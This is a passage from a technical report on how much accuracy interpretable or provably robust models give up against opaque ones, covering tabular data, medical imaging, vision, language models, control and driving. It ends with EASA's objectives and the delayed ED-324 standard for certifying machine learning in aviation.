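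In a larger test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned each model carefully, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This is a modest conclusion, because additive models only have to perform as well as the others on a few datasets to rule out a strict trade-off.

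*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers many more datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome (classification). It compares nine methods for regression and seven for classification. Four methods appear in both lists, so there are 12 distinct methods.

For regression, EBMs were the most accurate, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models and single decision trees did worse. The ranking changed little when the researchers tested the models on a quarter of the range of outcomes that had been left out of training. For classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other models were hard to rank. No measured property of a dataset, such as its size or how much its classes overlap, reliably predicted which classifier would be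 most accurate, so a developer who wants a simple classifier has to try several.

The study also tested a program that searches for the best sparse tree. Its trees were much smaller than those of a standard program and almost as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. However, the study included no opaque models, so it provides no evidence about how much accuracy the interpretable ones lost.

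### Tabular foundation models

The opaque alternatives have improved a great deal since these comparisons began. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of tables, mostly artificial ones generated from random networks of causes and effects. For a new task, an analyst gives it the labelled rows and the row to predict. The model compares them and makes its prediction without changing its parameters.

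The first version of TabPFN, the best-known family of pretrained models for tabular data, could handle only 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million parameters that can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. Such models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate predictors on standard benchmarks.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that provides the best current measure of the gap. The leaderboard compares methods by "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets. Lower scores are better. The error measure depends on the task (for yes-or-no outcomes it is 1 minus the AUC). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of 99 entries as they stood in autumn 2026. The table shows a selection of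 them, using the tuned and combined version of each method that has one.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM (additive model) | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
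| Linear model | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The EBM, an additive model, beats the random forest overall and is not far behind boosted trees. On a dataset that matched the average, its error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's and about 22% higher than LimiX-2's. For example, if an EBM has an AUC of 0.85, LimiX-2 might reach about 0.88. The leaderboard's ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and LimiX-2 would beat it on about 98%.

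These results undermine Rudin's claim that complex networks can't do better than simple models on noisy tables, at least as a general rule. Additive models roughly matched the opaque models of 2020 but clearly trail those of 2026. The gap also depends on the kind of outcome being predicted. A linear model does especially badly at regression, while the EBM is closer to the best methods in regression than in classification.

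Averages like these can exaggerate practical differences. Reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as a 50% improvement, the same as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. Some of the gap may come from datasets on which every method is nearly perfect. Those datasets also have the least noise, and Rudin's theory is consistent with a complex model winning on them. The averages don't show how much each dataset contributes. On the other hand, the EBM score comes from several models combined, and a single readable additive model might do slightly worse.

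The leaderboard also assumes that new cases resemble the training data. Prior Labs tested its models on a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes cases from a later period or from an unseen group, such as a new hospital. Ordinary neural networks, carefully tuned and combined, were still the most accurate on those datasets and on very large ones, though TabPFN-3.5 had narrowed the gap. Cheng and colleagues list 41 entries for this benchmark, but none is an additive model. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose in a new hospital, which is often what a safety engineer most needs to know.

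A foundation model is also harder to assure than its parameter count suggests, because every prediction depends on the labelled rows as well as the parameters. Replacing a few rows can change the output for all future patients, and a proof would have to handle attention over the whole table. Developers can still use such a model to quickly estimate how much accuracy a simple model is losing, because it needs little tuning. Rudin's 2018 paper recommends opaque models for this purpose.

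### The pneumonia models

The pneumonia case shows why a model that is more accurate on test data may be more dangerous. In the 1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another team on the project had trained a rule-based model on the same data. Because patients with asthma usually received intensive care, which improved their survival, the model learned the false rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and might have learned others that nobody knew about. The researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

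Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The additive models were slightly more accurate than both opaque ones. They had also learned the false lesson about asthma, but it was a separate term that doctors could set to zero. Deleting the asthma column from an opaque model's data might not have helped, because other columns, such as one for wheezing, could have carried the same information.

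A higher AUC would not have revealed this fault, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care and a model that rated them as low-risk predicted their outcomes well. Correcting the asthma term would probably have lowered the measured accuracy while making the model safer. When an opaque model beats a simple one on historical records, some of its advantage may come from similar patterns, which would disappear or do harm once people acted on the predictions.

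Inspection works only if someone checks the relevant term and knows enough to see that it is wrong. A false pattern that looked medically plausible could easily go unnoticed. Inspection also becomes harder as the number of terms grows. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues predicted hospital readmissions from nearly 4,000 inputs, and the additive model matched boosted trees at an AUC of about 0.78. A doctor could read any one of the curves, but checking them all at one minute each would take more than 60 hours.

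### Objections to the case for simple models

The choice of datasets can decide the result of these comparisons. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51, after removing duplicates, tables derived from images, artificial data and datasets with quality problems, among others. Conclusions from 10 or 20 datasets are therefore fragile, including those that favour additive models. Rudin suspects a bias against simpler models, because journals tend to reject papers that report no improvement. This encourages researchers to choose datasets that favour their own models and to spend little effort tuning the simpler ones.

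Another objection is that simple models depend on hand-made inputs. Rudin's claim covers data with meaningful columns, and the best models in the New York project used columns the team had built over several rounds of work. Comparing them with an opaque model that gets only the raw data is unfair to the opaque model, but if both get the improved columns, a small gap may mainly reflect how much of the problem the experts had already solved. Lipton objects that hand-made inputs move complexity from the model into the preparation of its data. In a safety-critical system, engineers would have to test the code that computes those inputs as carefully as they test the model.

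The most serious safety objection is that a small gap in accuracy can still lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital network screens a million people, of whom 1% have a dangerous condition. If one model detects 90% of these cases and another detects 89% with the same number of false alarms, the second misses 100 more people, even though the two might look equally good on a benchmark.

A small test may not detect such a gap. With 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points on each model's error rate at 99% confidence. Running both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, but a rare condition still leaves few positive cases. If 1% of 10,000 people have the condition, there are about 100 positive cases, and a one-point difference in detection rate is one patient. Finding "no significant difference" in a test of that size is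 weak evidence that the simple model is as safe as the complex one.

The cases on which two models disagree are more informative than the models' average scores. A developer can collect these cases and ask a specialist which model was right and why. If the opaque model correctly identifies patients with an unusual combination of symptoms, the simple model may need another term or a different form. If the opaque model's advantage comes from something like the asthma pattern, the developer has a good reason to prefer the simple model despite its lower score.

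## How much accuracy does a simple model lose on images, language and control?

In a table of patients, the blood pressure column means the same thing in every row, but the same pixel may show a tyre in one photograph and sky in the next. A slight movement of the camera changes almost every pixel. A sound recording is a list of air pressures, thousands for each second, and a listener can learn nothing from a single one. Words mean something by themselves, but a nearby "not" can reverse that meaning.

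Models that add up one curve per input cannot detect edges between pixels. Take two neighbouring pixels, each black or white, with an edge between them whenever they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each pixel is white in half the cases with an edge and half the cases without one, so a curve for either pixel doesn't help. Adding a pairwise term would solve this problem, but a car consists of thousands of edges that can appear anywhere in the picture. A model therefore has to learn features such as edges and wheels before it can classify the picture. Rudin's case for simple models, including the Rashomon argument, depends on people having already supplied such features.

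Developers can simplify a model either by using a smaller or shallower network, or by keeping a large one and building in a part that people can read or a property that engineers can prove.

Shrinking a network lowers its accuracy and rarely makes it readable. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected reference figures for ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the fairly small ResNet-18 is 93.0% accurate, a larger WideResNet 96.0%, and the best model 99.5%. ResNet-18 still has about 11 million parameters, far too many for a person to read. Smaller networks are easier to verify, but the tiny vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were only about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. Most research has therefore taken the second route.

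### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper about a chest X-ray classifier, describes how the best-known design, ProtoPNet, works:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region.
2. The model compares every cell with each prototype, a learned list of the same length.
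3. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match anywhere in the image.
4. It multiplies these matches by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

Suppose the score for "woodpecker" is 2 times the match with a red crown plus 1.5 times the match with a barred wing. If the matches are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. This sum is a faithful explanation because the matches produce the score. But the convolutional network determines what counts as a match, and nobody can read that part. Two regions might match because of their colour or blur instead of the feature a person would notice.

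*What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) compares prototype networks with ordinary networks built on the same convolutional layers, on a task that combines images with genetic data. The table shows accuracy from the images, averaged so each class counts equally.

| Convolutional part | Ordinary network | Prototype network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.1% | +0.7 points |
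| DenseNet-161 | 84.0% | 80.5% | −3.5 points |
| VGG-16 | 70.1% | 72.4% | +2.3 points |

The prototype version was more accurate in two of the three comparisons. However, the ordinary DenseNet was the most accurate of the six models, so a developer who chose a readable network instead would lose 3.5 points of accuracy.

A prototype network can also have too many prototypes to read comfortably. For a dataset of animal photographs, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists 490 prototypes for ProtoPNet, of which about 184 were relevant to a typical image. A later design, PIP-Net, used 206 prototypes, of which about 70 were relevant. Even 70 comparisons are a lot to check before trusting one decision.

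These results may not hold in medicine. A cancer may fill only a tiny part of a mammogram, and radiologists look for differences between the left and right breast. A model that scores small patches separately can point to a suspicious spot, but it can't compare the breasts unless a later step combines the patches. The same problem arises with an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, which doctors judge by comparing the heart's width with the chest's. A hospital would need to test the readable model against an ordinary one with the same convolutional part, using the hospital's own patients and the false-alarm rate it intends to use.

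### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from an image and then classifies from those concepts alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes the two steps as ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where x is the image, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the answer. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart". A doctor who disagrees with one can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. Training usually needs concept labels as well as diagnoses, and labelling the concepts takes experts' time.

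How much accuracy a model loses depends mainly on its list of concepts. A strict bottleneck discards any information that the task needs but the list omits. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid designs that add an unlabelled channel to carry this information. The channel recovers accuracy, but part of the decision then bypasses the readable concepts.

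Information can also get past the bottleneck without a separate channel, a fault called concept leakage. Suppose two species of gull, equally common, have identical values for every listed concept. Someone who knew only the true concepts would have to guess between them and would be right 50% of the time. But a model usually predicts probabilities, and its value for "grey back" might be 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for the other. The second function can learn to use this difference and reach, say, 90%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as this surplus:

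leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

For the gulls it is 40 percentage points. A leaky model may therefore appear to be readable without losing accuracy, even though it isn't using the concepts as labelled. Leakage also undermines corrections. If an expert changes a concept's score from 0.94 to 1, the hidden signal disappears and the answer may get worse.

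Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer match the images, and retraining the model. A model that really classified by concepts would then do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, so any accuracy above that comes from leakage. One popular design, the label-free concept bottleneck, leaked strongly because its final layer could recover the class from continuous concept scores.

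*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two more flexible designs scored about 0.1, and an energy-based design scored only 0.002. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so its low score doesn't make its decisions any more readable.

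*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before the final step. Both gulls then get a 1 for "grey back", and accuracy falls back to 50%. Rounding is only a partial fix, because a model could still encode the species in a wrong value for some unimportant concept. A developer who claims that a bottleneck makes a model readable should report its accuracy with rounded concepts and the result of the shuffling test.

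### B-cos networks

B-cos networks have no named concepts. They change the basic calculation so that a neuron responds strongly only when its input points in the same direction as its weights. With the weights scaled to length 1, a neuron computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

where w · x is the usual weighted sum and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. Take B = 2 and an input of (3, 4). A neuron with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 1.8. One with weights (0.6, 0.8) points exactly the same way as the input and outputs the full 5.

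For any one image, a B-cos network is equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels. A ReLU network also reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant for each image, but its weights usually look like noise. Training a B-cos network pushes these weights to line up with the patterns that matter, so a plot of the weights tends to look like the relevant part of the image.

Simpler image classifiers lose little accuracy. *B-cos Networks* (2022) removed batch normalisation, ReLU and max pooling from several standard ImageNet classifiers. The B-cos version of VGG-11 was more accurate than the original, and the others were slightly less accurate, by 1.1 points in one case. With longer training, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2% accuracy, according to *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). The best ordinary ImageNet model is 91.0% accurate, but most of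 the gap comes from larger designs and more training data.

*B-cosification* (2024) converts existing networks by fine-tuning them, so developers don't have to train from scratch, and the converted networks have competitive accuracy. To test the explanations, the researchers tiled several images into a grid and measured how much of the explanation for a class fell on the tile showing that class. The converted networks scored 33 to 71 percentage points higher than conventional ones.

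A B-cos explanation accounts exactly for one decision, but its weights change with every image. An accident investigator could use it to find what a classifier responded to, but it wouldn't give an engineer a rule for predicting the next decision.

### The price of provable robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and with a proof that no change to the image up to a stated size can alter the answer. Correctness is a separate condition because the proof, called a certificate, shows only that an answer is stable, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. For example, a model that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may have a valid certificate for that answer.

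Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in two ways. An L∞ limit of 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to two brightness steps. An L2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 limit of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps or all of them by about 0.65 of a step. Changing every value by two steps gives an L2 distance of about 111/255, or about three times that limit. Certified accuracies under the two measures are therefore not directly comparable.

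The table gives leading results. The last column shows the best ordinary accuracy in Bunzel's collection.

| Images | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | 99.5% |
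| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | L∞, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 91.0% (full-size images) |

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the L2 results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the L∞ results on CIFAR-10, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports the results on small ImageNet pictures.

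The last column overstates the accuracy lost to certification, because the best ordinary models are much larger than most of the certified ones. Melis and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using two networks of the same seven-layer design. The first, the "teacher", was trained on deliberately altered images, a method called adversarial training. The second learned from the teacher while also minimising a worst-case error calculated by interval arithmetic. Its clean accuracy was 9.5 percentage points lower than the teacher's for changes of 2/255 (79.2% against 88.7%) and about 20 points lower for changes of 8/255 (53.7% against 73.6%).

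Making the teacher robust had already reduced its accuracy. Across 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. The teacher resisted strong attacks on 72% of images at 2/255, compared with 68% for the certified network, but a verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. A developer who chooses the certified network gains provable robustness but loses accuracy and a little measured robustness.

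LipNeXt's robustness proofs follow from its architecture. Each layer has a norm of at most 1, so the gap between two scores can shrink at most √2 times as fast as the image changes in L2 distance. If the winning score leads by 0.2, any change smaller than 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141, or about 36/255, cannot change the prediction. Checking this takes one run of the network regardless of its size, even for the ImageNet model with two billion parameters.

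On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised both clean accuracy, from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy, from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network deeper helped less, and certified accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 layers. A small network therefore isn't necessarily the best choice for engineers who need certified accuracy. However, the LipNeXt model trained on all of ImageNet is 34 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for input changes as large as convolutional models can handle.

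Randomised smoothing does not constrain the architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A clear majority guarantees, with high probability, that small changes to the image can't overturn the result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 75.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% certified accuracy for L2 changes up to 1, which is more than twice the largest L2 change in the table for CIFAR-10. Each certificate needed about 10,000 noisy copies and had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying every picture from a camera that takes 30 a second would need about 300,000 model runs a second.

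All these guarantees cover small changes to individual pixel values. Rain, glare or a camera knocked out of position can change an image far more, so high certified accuracy is poor evidence that a car's vision system will work well in bad weather.

### Language models with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, applies the concept bottleneck idea to text. It fills in masked words in a passage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept layer between the transformer and the final choice of word. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

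In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, the score for each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions. For instance, "insulin" might get 2.1 from a concept for diabetes, 0.8 from one for medication and 0.4 from a part that has no label, for a total of 3.3. An engineer can suppress a concept during use, without retraining, by reducing its contribution. In its release statement (2026), Guide Labs also promises that each word can be traced to the input and the training data.

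Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The extra computation would have helped those models anyway, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. In a fairer test, they trained two kinds of language model with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computation, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would be under 1% of a much larger model, so it adds far less overhead than making a transformer's weights sparse.

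The model loses little accuracy, but its readability is limited. The sum explains the last step, while the ordinary transformer below it still determines how active each concept is. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this, since removing a contribution does change a word's score. But the diabetes concept could still carry information about other things, which is the leakage problem again. Retraining a small version with shuffled labels would be a useful check.

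### Decision trees in place of neural controllers

A controller's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects over a run. Engineers can distil a neural policy into a decision tree by training the tree to imitate the network's recorded actions. They usually then let the tree take control, record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and train the tree again.

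The extra rounds are necessary because small differences accumulate. If a tree agrees with the network 99% of the time, independently at each step, it has a 0.7% chance of matching it throughout a 500-step run. Many disagreements are harmless, but one might crash the system. Engineers therefore need to compare returns as well as individual actions.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares linear rules, trees of 4 to 128 nodes and very small networks on tasks from balancing a pole to playing Atari games. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with a large distilled tree and removes branches step by step, measuring the reward after each cut. Both report the trade-off for particular tasks and model sizes. There is no general figure for the reward lost, so a developer has to measure reward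 against model size for their own system.

An average loss can also hide a safety problem, because a safety-critical controller's worst runs matter more than its average. Suppose the network always scores 500 and the tree averages 490, a loss of 2%. The tree might score slightly below 500 on every run, or it might score 500 on 49 runs out of 50 and 0 on the other.

A small tree that imitates well can be hard to find. In ACAS Xu, where the trees copied a table of scores instead of a network, even trees of up to 100 megabytes matched the table less closely than a far smaller network did. Distilling a controller also does not simplify its perception. The Atari controllers in the 2025 comparison received lists of object positions, not raw pixels. A car with a readable steering policy would still need an opaque vision network to supply its inputs.

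The assurance gained depends on whether engineers install the tree or the network. They can read the tree and check the action at every leaf, but if the network stays in control, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and a proof about the tree may not hold for the network.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

A modular driving system passes information through separate stages that detect objects, predict how they will move, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes. An end-to-end network learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a path or steering command.

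Engineers can test each stage of a modular system against its own standard, such as how often the detector misses a pedestrian within 50 metres. After a collision, they can check whether the car failed to detect the person or detected them and planned badly. But much like a strict concept bottleneck, a modular system can lose useful information between stages. If the detector passes on only "pedestrian, 20 metres, walking", the planner can't use the fact that the person is looking at a phone. End-to-end training can preserve such details, and it can adjust every stage to improve the final result.

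Many real systems fall between modular and end-to-end designs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) classes Baidu's Apollo and Boss, Carnegie Mellon's entry in a US robot-car contest, as modular, and NVIDIA's PilotNet as end-to-end. It places the research systems TransFuser, UniAD and LAV close to a hybrid category because their training also rewards correct intermediate outputs. Engineers can test these outputs, but a correct map of nearby cars, for example, is weak evidence that the planner used the map if it also receives the learned features behind it. The planner may then rely on information that the map doesn't show, as in concept leakage.

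No fair measurement shows how much driving performance a modular design loses, if any. Companies' crash rates don't isolate the effect of the design, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, roads and speeds. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes the problems with benchmarks. Open-loop tests compare a system's planned path with a recording of a real drive. They are inexpensive and realistic, but the system's mistakes never affect what happens next. Closed-loop tests let the system drive in a simulator, but the other cars may behave unrealistically. DriveE2E replays real traffic around a simulated car, so the other drivers don't react to it. A convincing comparison would put both designs in the same car, with the same sensors and training data, and count failures over the same routes.

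| Task | Simplification | Accuracy lost | Assurance gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Prototype network | From 3.5 points lost to 2.3 gained, with the same convolutional part | Shows which regions matched which learned examples |
| Image classification | Concept bottleneck | Depends on the concept list, and leakage can hide the loss | Concepts that experts can read and correct, if leakage is low |
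| ImageNet | B-cos network | Small: about 1 point in one comparison, with a gain for VGG-11 | Exact account of each decision, but no general rule |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified training, L∞ 2/255 | 9.5 points against an adversarially trained network of the same design | Correct and provably stable answers for 65% of test images |
| ImageNet | Layers with norm 1, L2 36/255 | 34 points against the best ordinary model | Correct and provably stable answers for 41% of test images |
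| Language | Concept layer | Within about 10% of models trained with more computation | Exact breakdown of the final step, and control over concepts |
| Control | Distilled decision tree | Varies with the task and the size of the tree | Readable and checkable policy, if the tree is in control |
| Driving | Separate modules | No fair comparison | Separate tests for each stage, and easier fault-finding |

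## What do regulators and standards ask of someone who chooses a complex model?

A regulator can require a developer who wants to use a complex model to describe the architecture, give reasons for choosing it, compare it with simpler ones, or use the simplest one that works. For ACAS Xu, the developers would describe the 45 small networks, give the size of the original table as their reason, and report the tests of linear regression and decision trees as the comparison. Under the last requirement, they would have had to use one of those simpler models if it was good enough.

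Regulators and standards bodies often ask developers to describe their model, and sometimes to give reasons for choosing it. They rarely ask for a comparison with simpler models, and none of the main texts flatly requires the simplest one. Some of these texts are laws. Others are guidance or standards, which bind a developer only if a law, a contract or a regulator's decision makes them compulsory.

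### EASA's objectives on model choice

The aviation agency EASA published the most detailed text, Issue 2 of its concept paper, in March 2024. In it, the agency lists objectives for anyone seeking approval of a machine-learning system and describes how it expects applicants to meet each one. Three of these objectives concern the choice of model.

EASA's LM-01 reads, "The applicant should describe the ML model architecture." The description belongs in the planning documents and must include any sub-models. EASA sets no format for it and no limit on size.

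Under LM-02, the applicant must write down requirements for the training process. These cover the model family, model selection, explainability, activation functions, robustness and hyperparameters (settings the developers choose, such as the number of layers). The applicant must also describe how they selected and validated these requirements. This is close to a duty to give reasons, but the reasons can be thin. A requirement could explain a choice, as in "the activation function must be ReLU so that our verifier can handle it", but the list could also include "the activation function must be GELU" with no explanation.

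Of the three, only LM-07 deals directly with how complex a model should be. Under LM-07, the applicant should account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a model family. Bias is the error a model makes because it is too simple for the real pattern. Variance is how much its predictions change when developers retrain it on a different sample of data. For instance, a car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a straight line fits badly however much data there is (high bias). A very flexible curve fitted to ten noisy measurements could look quite different if fitted to ten new ones (high variance).

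EASA wants a model family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high. It notes that developers usually pick the model with the lowest error on validation data, but says "simpler models that have higher bias may be selected" if they still meet the performance requirements. It explains that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better.

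This allows a developer to use a small model that meets the requirements even though a larger one scored higher, but does not require it. LM-07 does imply some comparison, because a developer can't show that a model family's complexity is about right without considering other families. However, the alternatives need not be interpretable. A developer could compare an 18-layer image classifier with a 50-layer one and never try a prototype network or a decision tree.

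The objective also rests on the classical view that more complex models have higher variance. Göring and colleagues showed that this view can fail. As they made image classifiers wider, error on new images rose and then fell again. EASA asks for estimates of bias and variance rather than assumptions, and suggests methods such as k-fold sampling, which repeats the training with a different part of the data held out each time. The estimates could therefore favour the larger network. But they take longer to produce for a complex design, since ten rounds of training take minutes for a small additive model and might take months for a large vision network.

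A later objective, LM-08, is to check that the chosen model's bias and variance are acceptable, but the suggested measurement is weak. EASA defines them as the mean and variance of the error on the training data. A network that has memorised its training data makes no errors there, so both values are zero, which is a perfect score. LM-09 would catch such a network because it requires a test on separate data, but meeting LM-08 alone is poor evidence that a design isn't too complex.

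### Indirect pressure towards smaller models

Other parts of EASA's framework make complex models harder to approve without explicitly favouring simple ones. A large network may need a graphics processor to run fast enough, and EASA's existing hardware guidance does not cover the complicated and sometimes unpredictable timing of these chips. An applicant who installs a bought-in model must analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them, which is far easier for a small model built for one task than for a large pretrained one.

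The developer of an opaque model also has more work to do on explainability, but can still get approval. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists a more interpretable architecture as one way to meet EASA's explainability expectations, and an added explanation technique, such as a heatmap over an image, as another. Where nobody can fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

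The strictest limit applies to machine learning models regardless of their architecture or size. Aviation engineers give each software or hardware item an assurance level from A to E according to how bad its failure would be, with A for catastrophic failures. For now, EASA accepts machine learning only in items below level B. This could well exclude a collision-avoidance function such as ACAS Xu's, even though its networks are among the most thoroughly verified in the world.

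A very small model might avoid it, though, because engineers could use machine learning only to find the design. If training produces three readable rules, they can check the rules, adopt them as ordinary requirements and write conventional code that they can trace back to those requirements.

### How far EASA's objectives bind

EASA states in the foreword to Issue 2 of its concept paper that the document is not yet definitive guidance. But the agency can make the paper's objectives compulsory for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, meaning an additional requirement for technology that the normal rules don't cover. EASA wrote it after receiving a proposal to build a deep neural network into an aircraft system, because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability. The special condition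 requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in Issue 1 of the concept paper (2021). The wording in Issue 2 applies to a project only if EASA refers to it for that project.

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed a permanent set of rules, NPA 2025-07. According to its title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the proposal contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a way of meeting a requirement that the regulator has agreed in advance to accept, though an applicant may normally propose a different one.

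The proposal was still unfinished in autumn 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public could comment until March, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking use Issue 2 as the basis, so LM-01, LM-02 and LM-07, which are not yet part of a permanent rule, may well have successors in the final rules.

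EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, more advanced automation and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). Symbolic AI works from rules and facts that people have written down. Issue 2 covers only machine learning, so applicants who wanted to use a rule-based system instead had no guidance there. Adding symbolic AI could make it easier to get a readable alternative approved.

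### The delayed international standard

European and American aviation regulators usually accept the same technical standards, so manufacturers don't have to prove compliance twice. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body, and SAE, an American one, is writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, expected it to arrive in mid-2026.

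ED-324 has not been published. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a committee meeting planned for 7 December. Three companion documents, including one on use cases, have a target date of June 2027.

The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where failures are most dangerous. The draft includes a model design stage, but no one can rely on it as a requirement to justify or compare architectures until the committee publishes the final text. EASA worries that the standard may come too late to support the agency's own rules.

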